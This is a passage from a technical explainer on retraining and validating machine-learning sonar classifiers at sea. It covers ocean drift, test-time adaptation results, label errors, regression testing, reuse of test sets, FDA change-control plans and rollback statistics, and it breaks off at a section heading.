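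This assumes that most clips come from known types of ship. With eight channels, 600 scores accumulate in just over six minutes, so one unusual ship heard on every channel could fill the whole window and look like a change in the ocean. A longer window, or one score per encounter, reduces this risk but delays the warning.

Equipment faults can cause the same alarm. Acoustics Today lists noise from the sonar system itself as one of four general sources of unexpected signals, along with outside sources, propagation effects and unexpected reflections. The following patterns can help a crew tell a fault from a change in the water or a new target.

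| Likely cause | Scores of other contacts | Known ships | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New water | Rise for most contacts on most channels | More errors than before | Profile or noise differs from the archive |
| New type of target | Stay about the same | Labelled as well as before | No matching change |
| Faulty hydrophone | Rise on one channel | More errors on that channel | Noise or frequency response changes on that channel |

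These are only tendencies, and an unfamiliar target can appear when the water is also unfamiliar. An analyst can check whether the spacing of the contact's steady tones fits a known kind of engine and propeller. If it does, the contact is more likely to be a familiar ship in unfamiliar water.

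## How are sonar classifiers retrained during an operation, and what can go wrong?

A crew that finds its classifier unreliable can stop using it or update it with in-situ data, meaning recordings made in the place and conditions where it is being used. Local data usually helped in the TNO simulations, but those recordings came with labels. At sea, either a person has to label the new recordings or the software has to adapt without labels. Two US programmes rely on people to do the labelling, and adaptation without labels is still mostly a research topic.

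### SensorMAX: updates during a flight

SensorMAX is software from the US defence company Lockheed Martin that helps aircrews recognise underwater sounds. The company and the US Navy tried it in July 2026 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), two MH-60R helicopters flew several missions against an undersea threat and dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that send sound back by radio. When a new target appeared, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted data link. The company reports that retraining took under five minutes each time. That figure does not include labelling the sound or testing the new model.

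Lockheed Martin's product page *SensorMAX* describes a system that combines a general model of signals with classifiers smaller than a megabyte, which operators can retrain on consumer graphics chips. A megabyte holds about 250,000 numbers at standard precision, while ResNet-18, a common network in ship-noise research, has about 11 million. Over a link carrying 100 kilobits per second, a one-megabyte update takes 80 seconds to send and ResNet-18 takes about an hour. Such a small update suggests that the general model stays fixed during retraining, though the page does not state this.

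Retraining used to be much slower, according to two members of the development team interviewed in *Putting the Artisan's Brain in a Box* (Laird, 2026). At an exercise in 2024, the helicopter had to land, and someone carried the data to a secure room, retrained the model and carried it back. The team cut this to 37 minutes with the rotors still turning. It later moved the data onto a wireless network, which proved inadequate at an exercise in May, so engineers rewrote the data pipeline overnight. At RIMPAC, the team retrained the model two or three times during each four-hour flight.

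Rob Ziemba, one of the two, told Laird that performance improved during the flight. But neither the interview nor the company's release gives a detection or false-alarm rate from before or after an update. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), a Defense News report based on the release, does not give one either. The one published performance figure is in Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*. A Lockheed Martin engineer told Fabey that in a first experiment, before RIMPAC, SensorMAX cut the time to initial detection of a standard training target by seven and a half minutes. The team had expected about five. The reduction is hard to judge without knowing how long detection normally takes, and the figure does not separate the effect of retraining from that of the software as a whole.

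We also learn little from RIMPAC about environment shift. Ziemba gave the changing ocean as a reason for retraining, but the retraining described in the release was for learning the sound of a new target. The team had planned to update the helicopter's model with recordings from a low-frequency array on an uncrewed surface vehicle, which would have tested a change of sensor. Laird reports that administrative restrictions prevented this.

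### Project AMMO: from months to days

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that uncrewed underwater vehicles use to recognise mines. The US Navy started it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Verdict reported that the Navy was concerned about models that were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Five software companies built the project's tools.

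The old delay arose mainly because software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance, as Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, explains in its blog post *Mean time to effect* (2026). Computing time added little. By 2024, according to Bloomberg, the Navy could send a new model to a surfaced vehicle without taking the vehicle out of the water. DIU officials told Bloomberg that rapid retraining was necessary because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

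According to DIU's catalogue entry *Arize Ai*, the tools must monitor the deployed model, get data off the vehicle, support retraining and convert the new model to run on the vehicle's hardware, so that developers can validate and redeploy it quickly. The tool it describes also groups similar data, which helps developers notice new kinds of target.

Published figures for the time saved differ, partly because they cover different steps. Domino Data Lab (2024) reported a smaller saving than DIU did on the same day.

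| Source | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, as reported by Verdict, June 2024 | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| A DIU project leader, quoted by Bloomberg, 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining | Months | Weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Deploying to vehicles | 6 months | 6 days |

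Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the tools cut update time by 97% at an exercise in autumn 2023. That would shorten a six-month update to five and a half days, which fits DIU's account. Commander Eli Ford, a principal assistant programme manager in the Navy, said that teams at the exercise collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the models to operators.

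These accounts are good evidence that updates became much faster, but none gives the share of mines found before and after an update, so it is unknown whether the models also became more accurate. DIU told Bloomberg that the AI tools had halved the time needed to search the seabed, but that figure compares searches with and without the tools, not before and after an update. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes a Domino executive as saying that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. The Navy did not immediately comment. Such a move would change both the mines and the seabed, and a model that is ready to install in a week may still miss mines.

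### Which parts of the model change

A typical classifier has an encoder and a small final layer, which turns the encoder's features into class scores. With 512 features and four classes, the final layer has 512 × 4 + 4 = 2,052 adjustable numbers, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18 encoder.

If developers fine-tune the whole network on new labelled examples, it can learn new features, but it can also memorise the examples if there are few of them. Freezing the encoder and training only the final layer is faster and needs fewer labels. This fails if the encoder discards the sound that distinguishes the new target, because the final layer cannot recover it. With either method, sixty clips from one passage of a submarine add little variety, because they share the same speed, the same day and much the same water.

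Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model on incoming data that carries no labels. The simplest kind updates normalisation statistics. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature x:

x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. A deployed network normally uses the μ and σ saved from the training data. An adapted network instead calculates them from the latest batch of clips, which can cancel a constant shift caused by a new hydrophone.

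TENT, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the class scores:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is low when the network is confident. For example, scores of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and scores of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. By lowering entropy, TENT makes the network more confident, on the assumption that the network's best guess is usually right.

Teacher-student methods use two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's labels, and the teacher slowly follows the student. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the rule after each batch is

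teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student

A batch has 16 five-second clips, so one channel fills it in 80 seconds. If the student changed suddenly and then stayed the same, the teacher would take about 15 hours to move halfway towards it. Averaging this slowly protects the teacher from a few bad batches.

### Seven scenes and a stream of ships

Hu and colleagues tested such methods on ship noise. They trained networks on three of DeepShip's four ship types and kept the fourth as an unknown type, repeating this for each type. The test stream of 3,769 clips passed through seven simulated scenes, and the networks received no signal when the conditions changed.

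| Scene | Change to the recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Hydrophone A, with a different frequency response |
| 3 | Added noise, at an SNR of 5 dB |
| 4 | Hydrophone B, with noise at 10 dB |
| 5 | A second path 4 milliseconds late, and a filter that weakens sound below 400 Hz |
| 6 | Hydrophone C, with a strongly altered response, and noise at 15 dB |
| 7 | Hydrophone A again |

An unadapted network correctly labelled 68.8% of clips from known ship types, ignoring whether it would have rejected them as unknown. TENT and two other adaptive methods scored 71.6% to 72.1%, about 3 points higher, when the clips within each scene were shuffled. When the clips arrived in recording order, as they would at sea, the same methods scored 41.2% to 42.6%, about 27 points below the unadapted network. Random guessing among the three types would score about 33%.

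This happens because 16 consecutive clips often come from one ship. Suppose an internal feature averages +1 for tugs and −1 for cargo ships, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each type, and the boundary between them is at zero. A new hydrophone adds 3 to every value of the feature, so tugs average 4 and cargo ships 2. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean μ is 3 and the standard deviation σ is about 1, so normalising returns the tugs to about +1 and the cargo ships to about −1, as intended.

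If all 16 clips come from one tug, μ is 4 and σ is 0.2. Subtracting 4 puts the tug's average at zero, which removes the difference that identified it as a tug. Dividing by 0.2 then magnifies the small random differences between its clips. As a result, about half of them are classified as cargo, even if the hydrophone has not changed. TENT then makes the network more confident in these nearly random labels.

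The team's improved versions of the methods support this explanation. They keep the saved values of μ and σ and look for unknown ships across 20 batches instead of one. With these changes, TENT's accuracy recovered to 69.2%, about the same as with no adaptation.

In a second test, networks trained on all four DeepShip types classified recordings from ShipsEar, where the ships, water and equipment were all new. The unadapted network scored 46.9% on known types. TENT scored 28.9% in its original form and 39.3% in its improved form, both worse than no adaptation. Another adaptive method, GOLD, reached 69.5% after similar improvements. Adaptation can therefore help a lot or do harm in new conditions, and a crew without labels would find it hard to tell which was happening.

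### Adapting around frozen encoders

The team's own system, Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation (MSTA), keeps its main encoders frozen. It corrects the input for a new frequency response and adjusts the threshold for rejecting unknown ships using the latest 600 scores. It also averages its outputs over clips that seem to come from the same recording, so the order of the clips helps it. A teacher network supplies one eleventh of the final class scores. The rejection scores come only from frozen encoders, so the teacher's mistakes cannot affect them.

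MSTA's average H-score over three test streams was 57.2. The H-score combines labelling known ships with rejecting unknown ones, so it cannot be compared with the 42% and 72% above. On the main stream, again leaving rejection aside, MSTA's accuracy on known types was 78.5% in the simulated scenes and 74.8% on ShipsEar. It rejected 61.2% of unknown clips in the simulated scenes and 57.7% on ShipsEar, but also wrongly rejected 32.0% and 26.5% of known clips.

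Much of its advantage does not come from adaptation:

| Version | Mean H-score |
|---|---|
| One encoder, no adaptation | 28.9 |
| Five encoders and three pretrained audio models, no adaptation | 42.7 |
| The same, with averaging, a moving threshold and a teacher | 53.4 |
| Full MSTA | 57.2 |

Nearly half of the improvement from 28.9 to 57.2 came from using more networks. The rivals did not have the same collection of networks, so MSTA's 16.6-point lead over the best improved rival on the main stream is less informative.

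The simulated second path also favoured MSTA, because the test used a delay of 4 milliseconds and MSTA's input correction includes patterns for delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds. Real delays change as a ship moves. In the earlier example of a source 5 metres down, the delay halves as the ship sails from 130 to 300 metres away, which takes about 22 seconds at 15 knots. MSTA's correction averages over roughly the last 100 clips, or eight minutes, so it could adapt to a new hydrophone but not to a delay that changes this quickly. The DeepShip result also benefits from including ships that were in the training data. Across the three streams, MSTA labelled 87.9% of clips from those ships correctly, compared with 65.1% of clips from other ships.

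MSTA did worse than no adaptation in one further test, on vibration recordings from machine bearings, with an H-score of 65.7 against 74.7 for an unadapted model. New operating conditions pushed the scores of familiar bearings above the highest threshold MSTA allowed, so it rejected many of them. Raising that limit brought the H-score to 78.6, but Hu and colleagues made the change after seeing the failure. A crew would have no labelled results to show that the limit needed raising.

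### Wrong labels

Human labels avoid some of these problems but contain errors of their own. An operator who mislabels a whole encounter adds dozens of clips with the same wrong label, which does more damage than the same number of scattered mistakes. If an operator identifies each encounter correctly 90% of the time, a retraining set of five encounters has a 41% chance of containing at least one mislabeled encounter.

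An operator can identify a sound correctly but mark the wrong times for it. Suppose an operator marks ten minutes of sound as "submarine", but the submarine is audible for only six. Of the 120 five-second clips labeled "submarine", 48 contain only sea noise, and training on them makes false alarms more likely.

If every recording of a new submarine comes from one wet afternoon, the classifier may learn to recognise the rain instead of the submarine, even with accurate labels. Operators can reduce this risk by adding clips that the same sonobuoys recorded before the submarine arrived, labelled as background. RIMPAC was probably an easy case for labelling, since the organisers of an exercise know which submarines are taking part.

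Retraining can also go wrong when operators see the classifier's answer before giving their own. If they tend to accept it, the classifier's mistakes become training labels. Having operators label some sounds without seeing its answer would show how often this happens.

### Forgetting older conditions

Training on new recordings improves performance on those recordings, but ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve performance on older ones. In the earlier tug example, the classifier uses one number, D, with a boundary at zero. Tugs have D near +6 dB and cargo ships near −6 dB. After the second path appears, tugs are near −6 dB and cargo ships near −18 dB, so retraining on local recordings moves the boundary to −12 dB, and the classifier labels both types correctly. When the vessel returns to its home waters, both types are above −12 dB, and the classifier labels every cargo ship "tug".

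The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix older recordings into each retraining. This works when one model can fit both sets of conditions. One model cannot fit both here, because a value of −6 indicates a cargo ship in one place and a tug in the other. With equal numbers of each type in each place, no single boundary classifies more than 75% of ships correctly. The crew needs either a classifier with another input that reveals the second path or a separate classifier for each area. Many classifiers are easy to store if each is smaller than a megabyte, but the crew then has to choose the right one, which the sound speed profile could help with.

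Other methods limit how much the model can change. MSTA penalizes the student model when its outputs differ from the original model's, and after each update it gives every student parameter a 1% chance of being reset to its original value. After 100 updates, about 63% of the parameters have been reset at least once. Both measures help the model retain what it learned earlier but slow its learning. The seventh scene in the test stream repeats the second, so comparing results on the two could show forgetting, but the published scores are averages over the whole stream.

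### Errors that reinforce themselves

When a model trains on its own labels, it can learn to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the tug classifier averages D over the clips it has labelled "tug" and over those it has labelled "cargo ship", then moves the boundary to halfway between the two averages. If the second path appears suddenly, tugs at −6 and cargo ships at −18 are all labelled "cargo ship". With equal numbers of each, the cargo average becomes −12. The tug average stays at +6 because no new clips are labelled "tug", so the boundary moves to −3. The tugs, at −6, are still labelled "cargo ship", and further updates don't change this.

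If both types instead shift by the same 12 dB in three steps of 4 dB, the classifier can keep up. After the first step, tugs are at +2 and cargo ships at −10. All the labels are still correct, so the boundary moves to −4, and the next two steps work the same way. Self-training therefore suits gradual changes better than sudden ones, such as a move to a different set of sonobuoys. It also needs both types to keep appearing. If only tugs pass, the cargo average does not move, so the boundary moves too little, and by the third step the tugs are on the cargo side.

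In Hu and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher half of the weight in classification lowered the H-score from 54.0 to 50.8, because the teacher drifted towards the type of the ship then passing. Using a separate rejection threshold for each ship type lowered the score from 54.0 to 52.1. Unknown ships that the system mistook for one type raised that type's threshold, which made it easier for more unknown ships to pass as known.

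To limit such errors, MSTA's teacher learns only from clips that look familiar, get the same label from teacher and student, and match the majority label for their recording. These checks remove isolated mistakes but would miss a ship that both networks consistently mislabel, because agreement between two copies of a model is weak evidence that either is right.

### Corrupted data

Faulty recordings can look like real targets. If a loud ship overloads a hydrophone, the electronics cut off the peaks of the sound wave. Cutting the peaks of a 50 Hz tone evenly on both sides adds false tones at 150 and 250 Hz, which resemble machinery lines. A radio link that loses a fragment of sound twice a second creates a 2 Hz pulse that resembles a propeller's shaft rate. Retraining on such clips could teach the classifier to associate the fault with a submarine and raise an alarm whenever the fault returns.

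Software can check for cut-off peaks, missing samples and repeated clips before training. An operator can also compare neighbouring sonobuoys. If both pick up the ship well but a spectral line appears on only one, that line is suspect. Some faults will be found only after an update, so the training records need to link each clip to its buoy and time. Operators could then remove a bad buoy's clips and retrain. Lockheed Martin advertises this kind of data tracking for SensorMAX.

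Frequent updates make record-keeping more important. A helicopter that receives three updates in a four-hour flight uses four versions of the classifier, and two helicopters may label the same sound differently if only one has the latest version. The log therefore needs to record which version labelled each contact. Keeping the previous version on board lets the crew switch back to it during the flight if an update makes the alarms worse.

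## What evidence would validate a classifier retrained at sea?

A retrained classifier must meet three requirements. It must recognise the new sound, or familiar sounds in the new water. It must keep the abilities of the version it replaces. It must also warn the crew about inputs it cannot classify reliably, instead of giving them a confident wrong label. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes two opposite failures, forgetting old classes and being unable to learn new ones, and a method that guards against the first can cause the second.

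Several parts of the validation sequence proposed below are established practice elsewhere. Ship-noise researchers hold out whole ships for testing, software engineers run every new version against fixed tests, and medical regulators ask companies to compare a new version with the old one. The combination for sonar, the use of injected echoes as a release test, and the example limits are suggestions that would need trials at sea.

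### How little one encounter can show

Suppose a new version detects the target in all n test encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent encounters, no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
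| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Thirty encounters without a miss therefore cannot rule out a classifier that misses nearly one target in ten.

Clips from one encounter do not count as separate tests, because the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. If an encounter has m clips, and ρ is the correlation between the results on any two of them, the clips carry about as much information as

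m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent clips. With 16 clips and a correlation of 0.8, that is 16/13, or about 1.2. A longer recording barely helps, since 120 clips are worth 1.25 and no number of clips can be worth more than 1/ρ. Thirty such encounters supply 480 clips but only about 37 independent ones. If the classifier labels all 480 correctly, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 8%. A developer who treated the clips as independent would put it at 0.6%.

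Encounters can also be related. Thirty passes by one submarine on one afternoon share an engine, a crew and much the same water. They show how well the classifier finds that submarine on that afternoon, but are much weaker evidence of how well it would find the same class of submarine in another month.

### A validation sequence

| Step | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the labels | Misidentified contacts, wrong start and end times, faulty buoys | A mistake that every operator makes |
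| 2. Test on whole encounters kept out of training | Memorised ships and recordings | Failures at speeds or in water that those encounters lack |
| 3. Run a regression set | Lost abilities in the conditions that the set covers | Failures in any other condition |
| 4. Inject simulated targets into local background | Targets that local noise or clutter would hide | Differences between simulated and real targets |
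| 5. Run the old and new versions in parallel | A surge in false alarms, changed labels on live traffic | Targets that both versions miss |
| 6. Apply limits for release and rollback | Updates that break a limit set in advance | Harm too small or too rare to reach the limit |

The labels need checking first because every later step depends on them. A second operator can label each encounter without seeing the first operator's answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, and there are two possible labels, they agree on 82% of encounters and about 1% of the agreed labels are wrong. Real errors are less independent because both operators hear the same distorted sound. Wrong labels in the test data also cause a new version's correct answers to be scored as errors.

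The second step applies the rule that Hashemi and colleagues use for ship recordings, with one addition for sonobuoys. If four buoys record the same passage, all four recordings belong on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier could be trained on one buoy's recording and tested on another's.

A regression set is a fixed collection of labelled recordings that every new version of the classifier must pass. It guards against the loss of older abilities, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls catastrophic forgetting. Freezing most of the network may not prevent this loss. *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* (2026) concludes that forgetting does not happen in the feature extractor when old and new tasks follow the same probability distribution. If so, an update that changes only the final layer still needs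 the full regression test. Developers who mix old recordings into each retraining must keep the regression set out of the training data.

The results need to be reported separately for each ocean condition, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose the test set has 180 encounters in water that bends sound upwards and 20 in water that bends it downwards. Retraining raises the number of correct labels from 160 to 166 in the first group and lowers it from 16 to 10 in the second. The total is 176 both times, but accuracy in the second group has fallen from 80% to 50%.

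Dividing the test set by ocean conditions and range increases the number of encounters needed. Three shapes of sound speed profile, two levels of wind and two ranges give 12 groups, so at 30 encounters each, a navy would need 360 for every type of target. It would also need to allow for false rejections, because if 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of rejecting a good update, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. For a rarely encountered submarine, a few broad groups are more realistic, divided first by the seasonal change in the profile.

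To test for visible failure, developers can add recordings whose correct label is "unknown", such as vessel types absent from training and sound from a damaged hydrophone. They should also count how many known targets the classifier rejects, because otherwise a version that labeled everything "unknown" would pass. Current rejection scores might well fail this test, since the threshold Hu and colleagues tried in simulated sea conditions rejected unknown types only slightly more often than known ones. A cruder safeguard is to attach the tested range of profiles and noise levels to each update, so that the sonar display can warn the crew when current measurements fall outside it.

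### Injected targets and parallel running

In active sonar, a crew can test a retrained classifier by adding simulated target echoes to the raw hydrophone data. Software generates each echo by applying a simulated target and a simulated two-way channel to the transmitted pulse, then scales it to a chosen strength. The combined data pass through beamforming, the detector and the classifier, so the results include targets that the detector misses. If developers also train the classifier on such mixtures, as Kuijf and colleagues proposed, the test needs different simulated targets, because the classifier could otherwise score well by memorising the ones it was trained on.

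Injecting simulated echoes at many ranges and bearings shows where local clutter or noise hides a target. It also produces many test echoes quickly, and their number can mislead. If the classifier finds all 299 injected echoes, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but only for echoes from that simulator in that hour's background. Real targets may differ in ways the simulator leaves out. The method is weaker for passive sonar, because a recording of a ship already includes the effects of the ocean channel in which it was made.

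Parallel running tests the update on live traffic. The old version still controls the alarms while the new one classifies the same data without raising any, and an analyst examines the contacts on which they disagree. This saves labelling, because contacts that both versions classify the same way cannot show which is better. If the versions disagree on 5% of contacts, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

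A medical example shows how few test cases may help distinguish a new classifier from an old one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise a lung disease from scans. Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients and agreed on 290. The published counts imply that the new version was right on eight of the other ten. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the test did not establish an improvement, even with 300 patients.

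The study did meet a weaker standard called non-inferiority, which requires only evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin, in this case 10 percentage points. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software identifies, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. But a 10-point fall from 41% would lose about a quarter of the detections. A navy using this method should base the margin on how many extra missed submarines it would accept.

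### Using the same test again

Each time developers test an update, they learn something about the recordings in the test set, even if they see only whether the update passed or failed. If they keep the changes that pass and discard the rest, they can gradually fit the model to the test set.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case. The starting model was already the best possible, so each of 50 proposed changes made it worse. The test set had 100 cases, and the simulated developer searched for changes that happened to fit them. When each change was tested separately with a 10% risk of error, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of runs. The final test results indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. An honest team would probably do less damage, but the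 simulation shows that giving developers only a pass-or-fail answer does not sufficiently protect a reused test set.

The standard correction divides the permitted probability of wrongly approving a model among all the models that developers might propose. Each test has two possible results, and developers may propose a different model after each, so three successive tests allow for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible models. If the total permitted probability is 5%, each model's test gets about 0.7%. A single update needs 29 independent encounters without a miss to show a miss rate below 10%. With the correction, each of three updates needs 47 such encounters, and each of ten updates needs 95.

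Such caution also blocks good updates. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, most changes were improvements, and the developer could test up to 15 changes on a set of 800 cases. The simple correction approved two on average. The best of their new methods approved an average of 5.5 while still controlling the error. It passes the error allowance of each approved change on to later tests and accounts for the similarity between successive models.

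Another approach is to retire the test set. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe software that tests each new model against written conditions, such as "at least one point more accurate than the old model" or "changes at most 10% of the old model's predictions". It also counts how often developers have used the test set. When the agreed number of tests runs out, it asks for new data, and the old test set becomes material for development. For H tests with pass-or-fail answers, the number of labels needed is

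(H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ the permitted chance of a wrong result. For 32 tests with a 0.01% chance of error, this gives 6,279 labels for a margin of 5 points and 156,955 for a margin of 1 point.

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels reasonable for many users, because an engineer can label an image or a sentence in about two seconds. Sonar labels are scarcer because each has to come from an independent encounter, and the 4,218 ships in UniqueShip would not be enough even for a margin of 5 points. A navy could manage a looser test with three updates, a margin of 10 points and a 5% chance of error, which requires 254 encounters.

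### Limits for release and rollback

A navy should set its limits before anyone sees the results, so that people keen to approve an update cannot loosen them. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies such limits to medical models. The software tests each new version of a model on a fixed set, which in the paper's sepsis example has one record for each of 4,067 patients. It then approves the version, approves it with conditions, sends it for review or rejects it.

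An experiment with a sepsis model shows why it is useful to set both a fixed minimum for performance and a limit on how far it can fall below the original version's. The model's sensitivity was 0.702, which was above the minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the original's 0.723. The largest drop allowed was 0.015, so the software sent the model for review. The researchers deliberately altered data to trigger each decision, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative, so the experiment shows that the rules work as designed but not which limits a hospital should choose.

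AEGIS also raises a separate alarm when the version already in use is failing. Without it, a reader might take a rejected update to mean that the old version is working well. Afdideh and colleagues argue that if the old version is at risk, the case for releasing an acceptable new one becomes stronger.

After release, a crew needs a rollback test that it can check after every encounter. Ordinary significance tests do not permit this. Checking a 5% test five times as data accumulate raises the risk of a false result to about 14%. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids the problem. Suppose a miss rate of 10% is acceptable and one of 30% is not. A running score starts at zero and changes after each encounter:

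- A miss adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10.
- A detection adds ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25.

The crew rolls back the update if the score reaches +2.94 and accepts it if the score reaches −2.94. These thresholds keep the risk of rolling back a good update, and the risk of accepting a bad one, near 5% each. Three misses in a row are enough for a rollback, while acceptance takes at least 12 detections. On average the test needs about 20 encounters.

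Each of them must involve a target the crew knows is there, such as a submarine in an exercise or a towed source. Label-free monitoring can supplement the test, but it also needs a lot of data. In AEGIS, a score that compares new patients with old ones needed batches of at least 500 patients to detect every change of hospital. A false-alarm limit is quicker to check because a busy sonar makes thousands of decisions an hour.

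### Pre-approved changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for software that changes after approval. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again. These plans are optional, as the agency explained in a webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025).

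FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. Much of the 2024 protocol would suit sonar:

- Developers have no access to the test data, and the plan explains how they will prevent bias if they use a test set more than once.
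- The company compares each new version with both the original and the latest version. If it checked only the latest, ten updates that each lost 2 points could lose 20 points in total.
- If an update fails for a reason that the company cannot resolve, the company records the failure and does not release the update.
- The plan states whether an update will go to every device or only to certain sites, and whether there are criteria for rolling it back.

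The guidance also describes changes that fall outside such a plan. In one hypothetical example, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. A plan can cover retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the company must submit a new application to offer that feature. In another example, software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays learns to recognise a collapsed lung, which also falls outside its plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses.

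By analogy, retraining to reduce false alarms from local shrimp or shipping would fit easily into a naval plan. Learning to recognize a new submarine during a flight is closer to learning to detect a new disease. A navy could still approve the procedure in advance by specifying which part of the model may change, who labels the sound, which tests the update must pass and what the crew may use it for. The navy's own rules on retesting would also apply.

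Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis later, but a navy may never identify a submarine that leaves the area. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of patients. Fibresolve is still a useful precedent for a fallback. Its new version also needs a measure of lung capacity, and the software returns to the old version when that measure is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. A sonar classifier that uses the day's sound speed profile could likewise return to its older version when nobody has measured the profile.

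Experience with these plans is limited. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The Fibresolve update is a favourable example, but it comes from the developer's own team and reused the patients on whom the first version was tested. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

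### An update made within minutes

An operator may label one new contact and send an update minutes later, as the SensorMAX team did at RIMPAC. Five minutes of sound gives 60 clips, but if the correlation between clips is 0.8, they carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent clips. Training on all 60 leaves no recording of the new target for a test, while holding back half tests only whether the classifier recognises the rest of the same recording. Even if the classifier then detects the target's next passage, that is a single trial, and its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 95%.

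A few minutes are enough to check whether an update has made the classifier worse, though. A regression set of 360 encounters with 16 clips each has 5,760 clips, and a computer that processes 100 clips a second can finish it in about a minute. The crew can also run the updated classifier on the past hour of local background sound and count false alarms. After a fast update, the crew can therefore have good evidence that the classifier has kept its old abilities but almost no evidence that it has gained the new one.

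That may be enough to justify using the update. Suppose the old version detects 10% of the new submarine's passages. If the update has an even chance of raising this to 60% and otherwise changes nothing, the expected rate is 35%. Waiting for 30 more encounters could take longer than the operation, and the crew would have the weaker classifier throughout. In medicine, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues similarly argue that slow re-approval delays benefits to patients, and Eglovitch reports on a survey whose researchers call the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity".

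The greater danger is that a crew will conclude too much when the updated classifier detects nothing. Suppose the crew thinks there is an even chance that the submarine has passed. If the detection rate is 35%, the lack of a detection should lower that chance only to 39%. A crew that believed the rate was 90% would lower it to 9% and might declare the area clear. With so little evidence, an analyst can use the updated classifier's detections to pick out contacts to examine, but should not treat the lack of a detection as a sign of safety.

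A crew can limit the remaining risk by running the new version alongside the old one, so that an alarm from either reaches the operator. This keeps detection of familiar targets from falling below the old version's rate, but it increases false alarms. If each version has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the eight-channel sonar described earlier could go from 58 false alarms an hour to as many as 115. The new version could expire at the end of the flight unless further encounters confirm it, while developers ashore use the recording for a slower and better-tested update.

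## How do navies test sonar software across ocean conditions?

Much of the public record on testing sonar software comes from the US Navy. Its submarines use a sonar processing system called A-RCI (Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion), which runs on commercial computers that the Navy can replace often. Each new version of the software is called an Advanced Processing Build (APB) and is numbered by year. APB-11, for example, is the 2011 build. The Navy produced a build every year at first, and later every other year.

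The public test reports on A-RCI and two other US sonars cover conventional processing, such as beamforming, tracking and displays, and a human operator makes the decisions. They do not mention learned classifiers. But a navy testing a learned classifier would face the same shortage of target submarines, ship time and varied ocean conditions.

### Four steps to a new build

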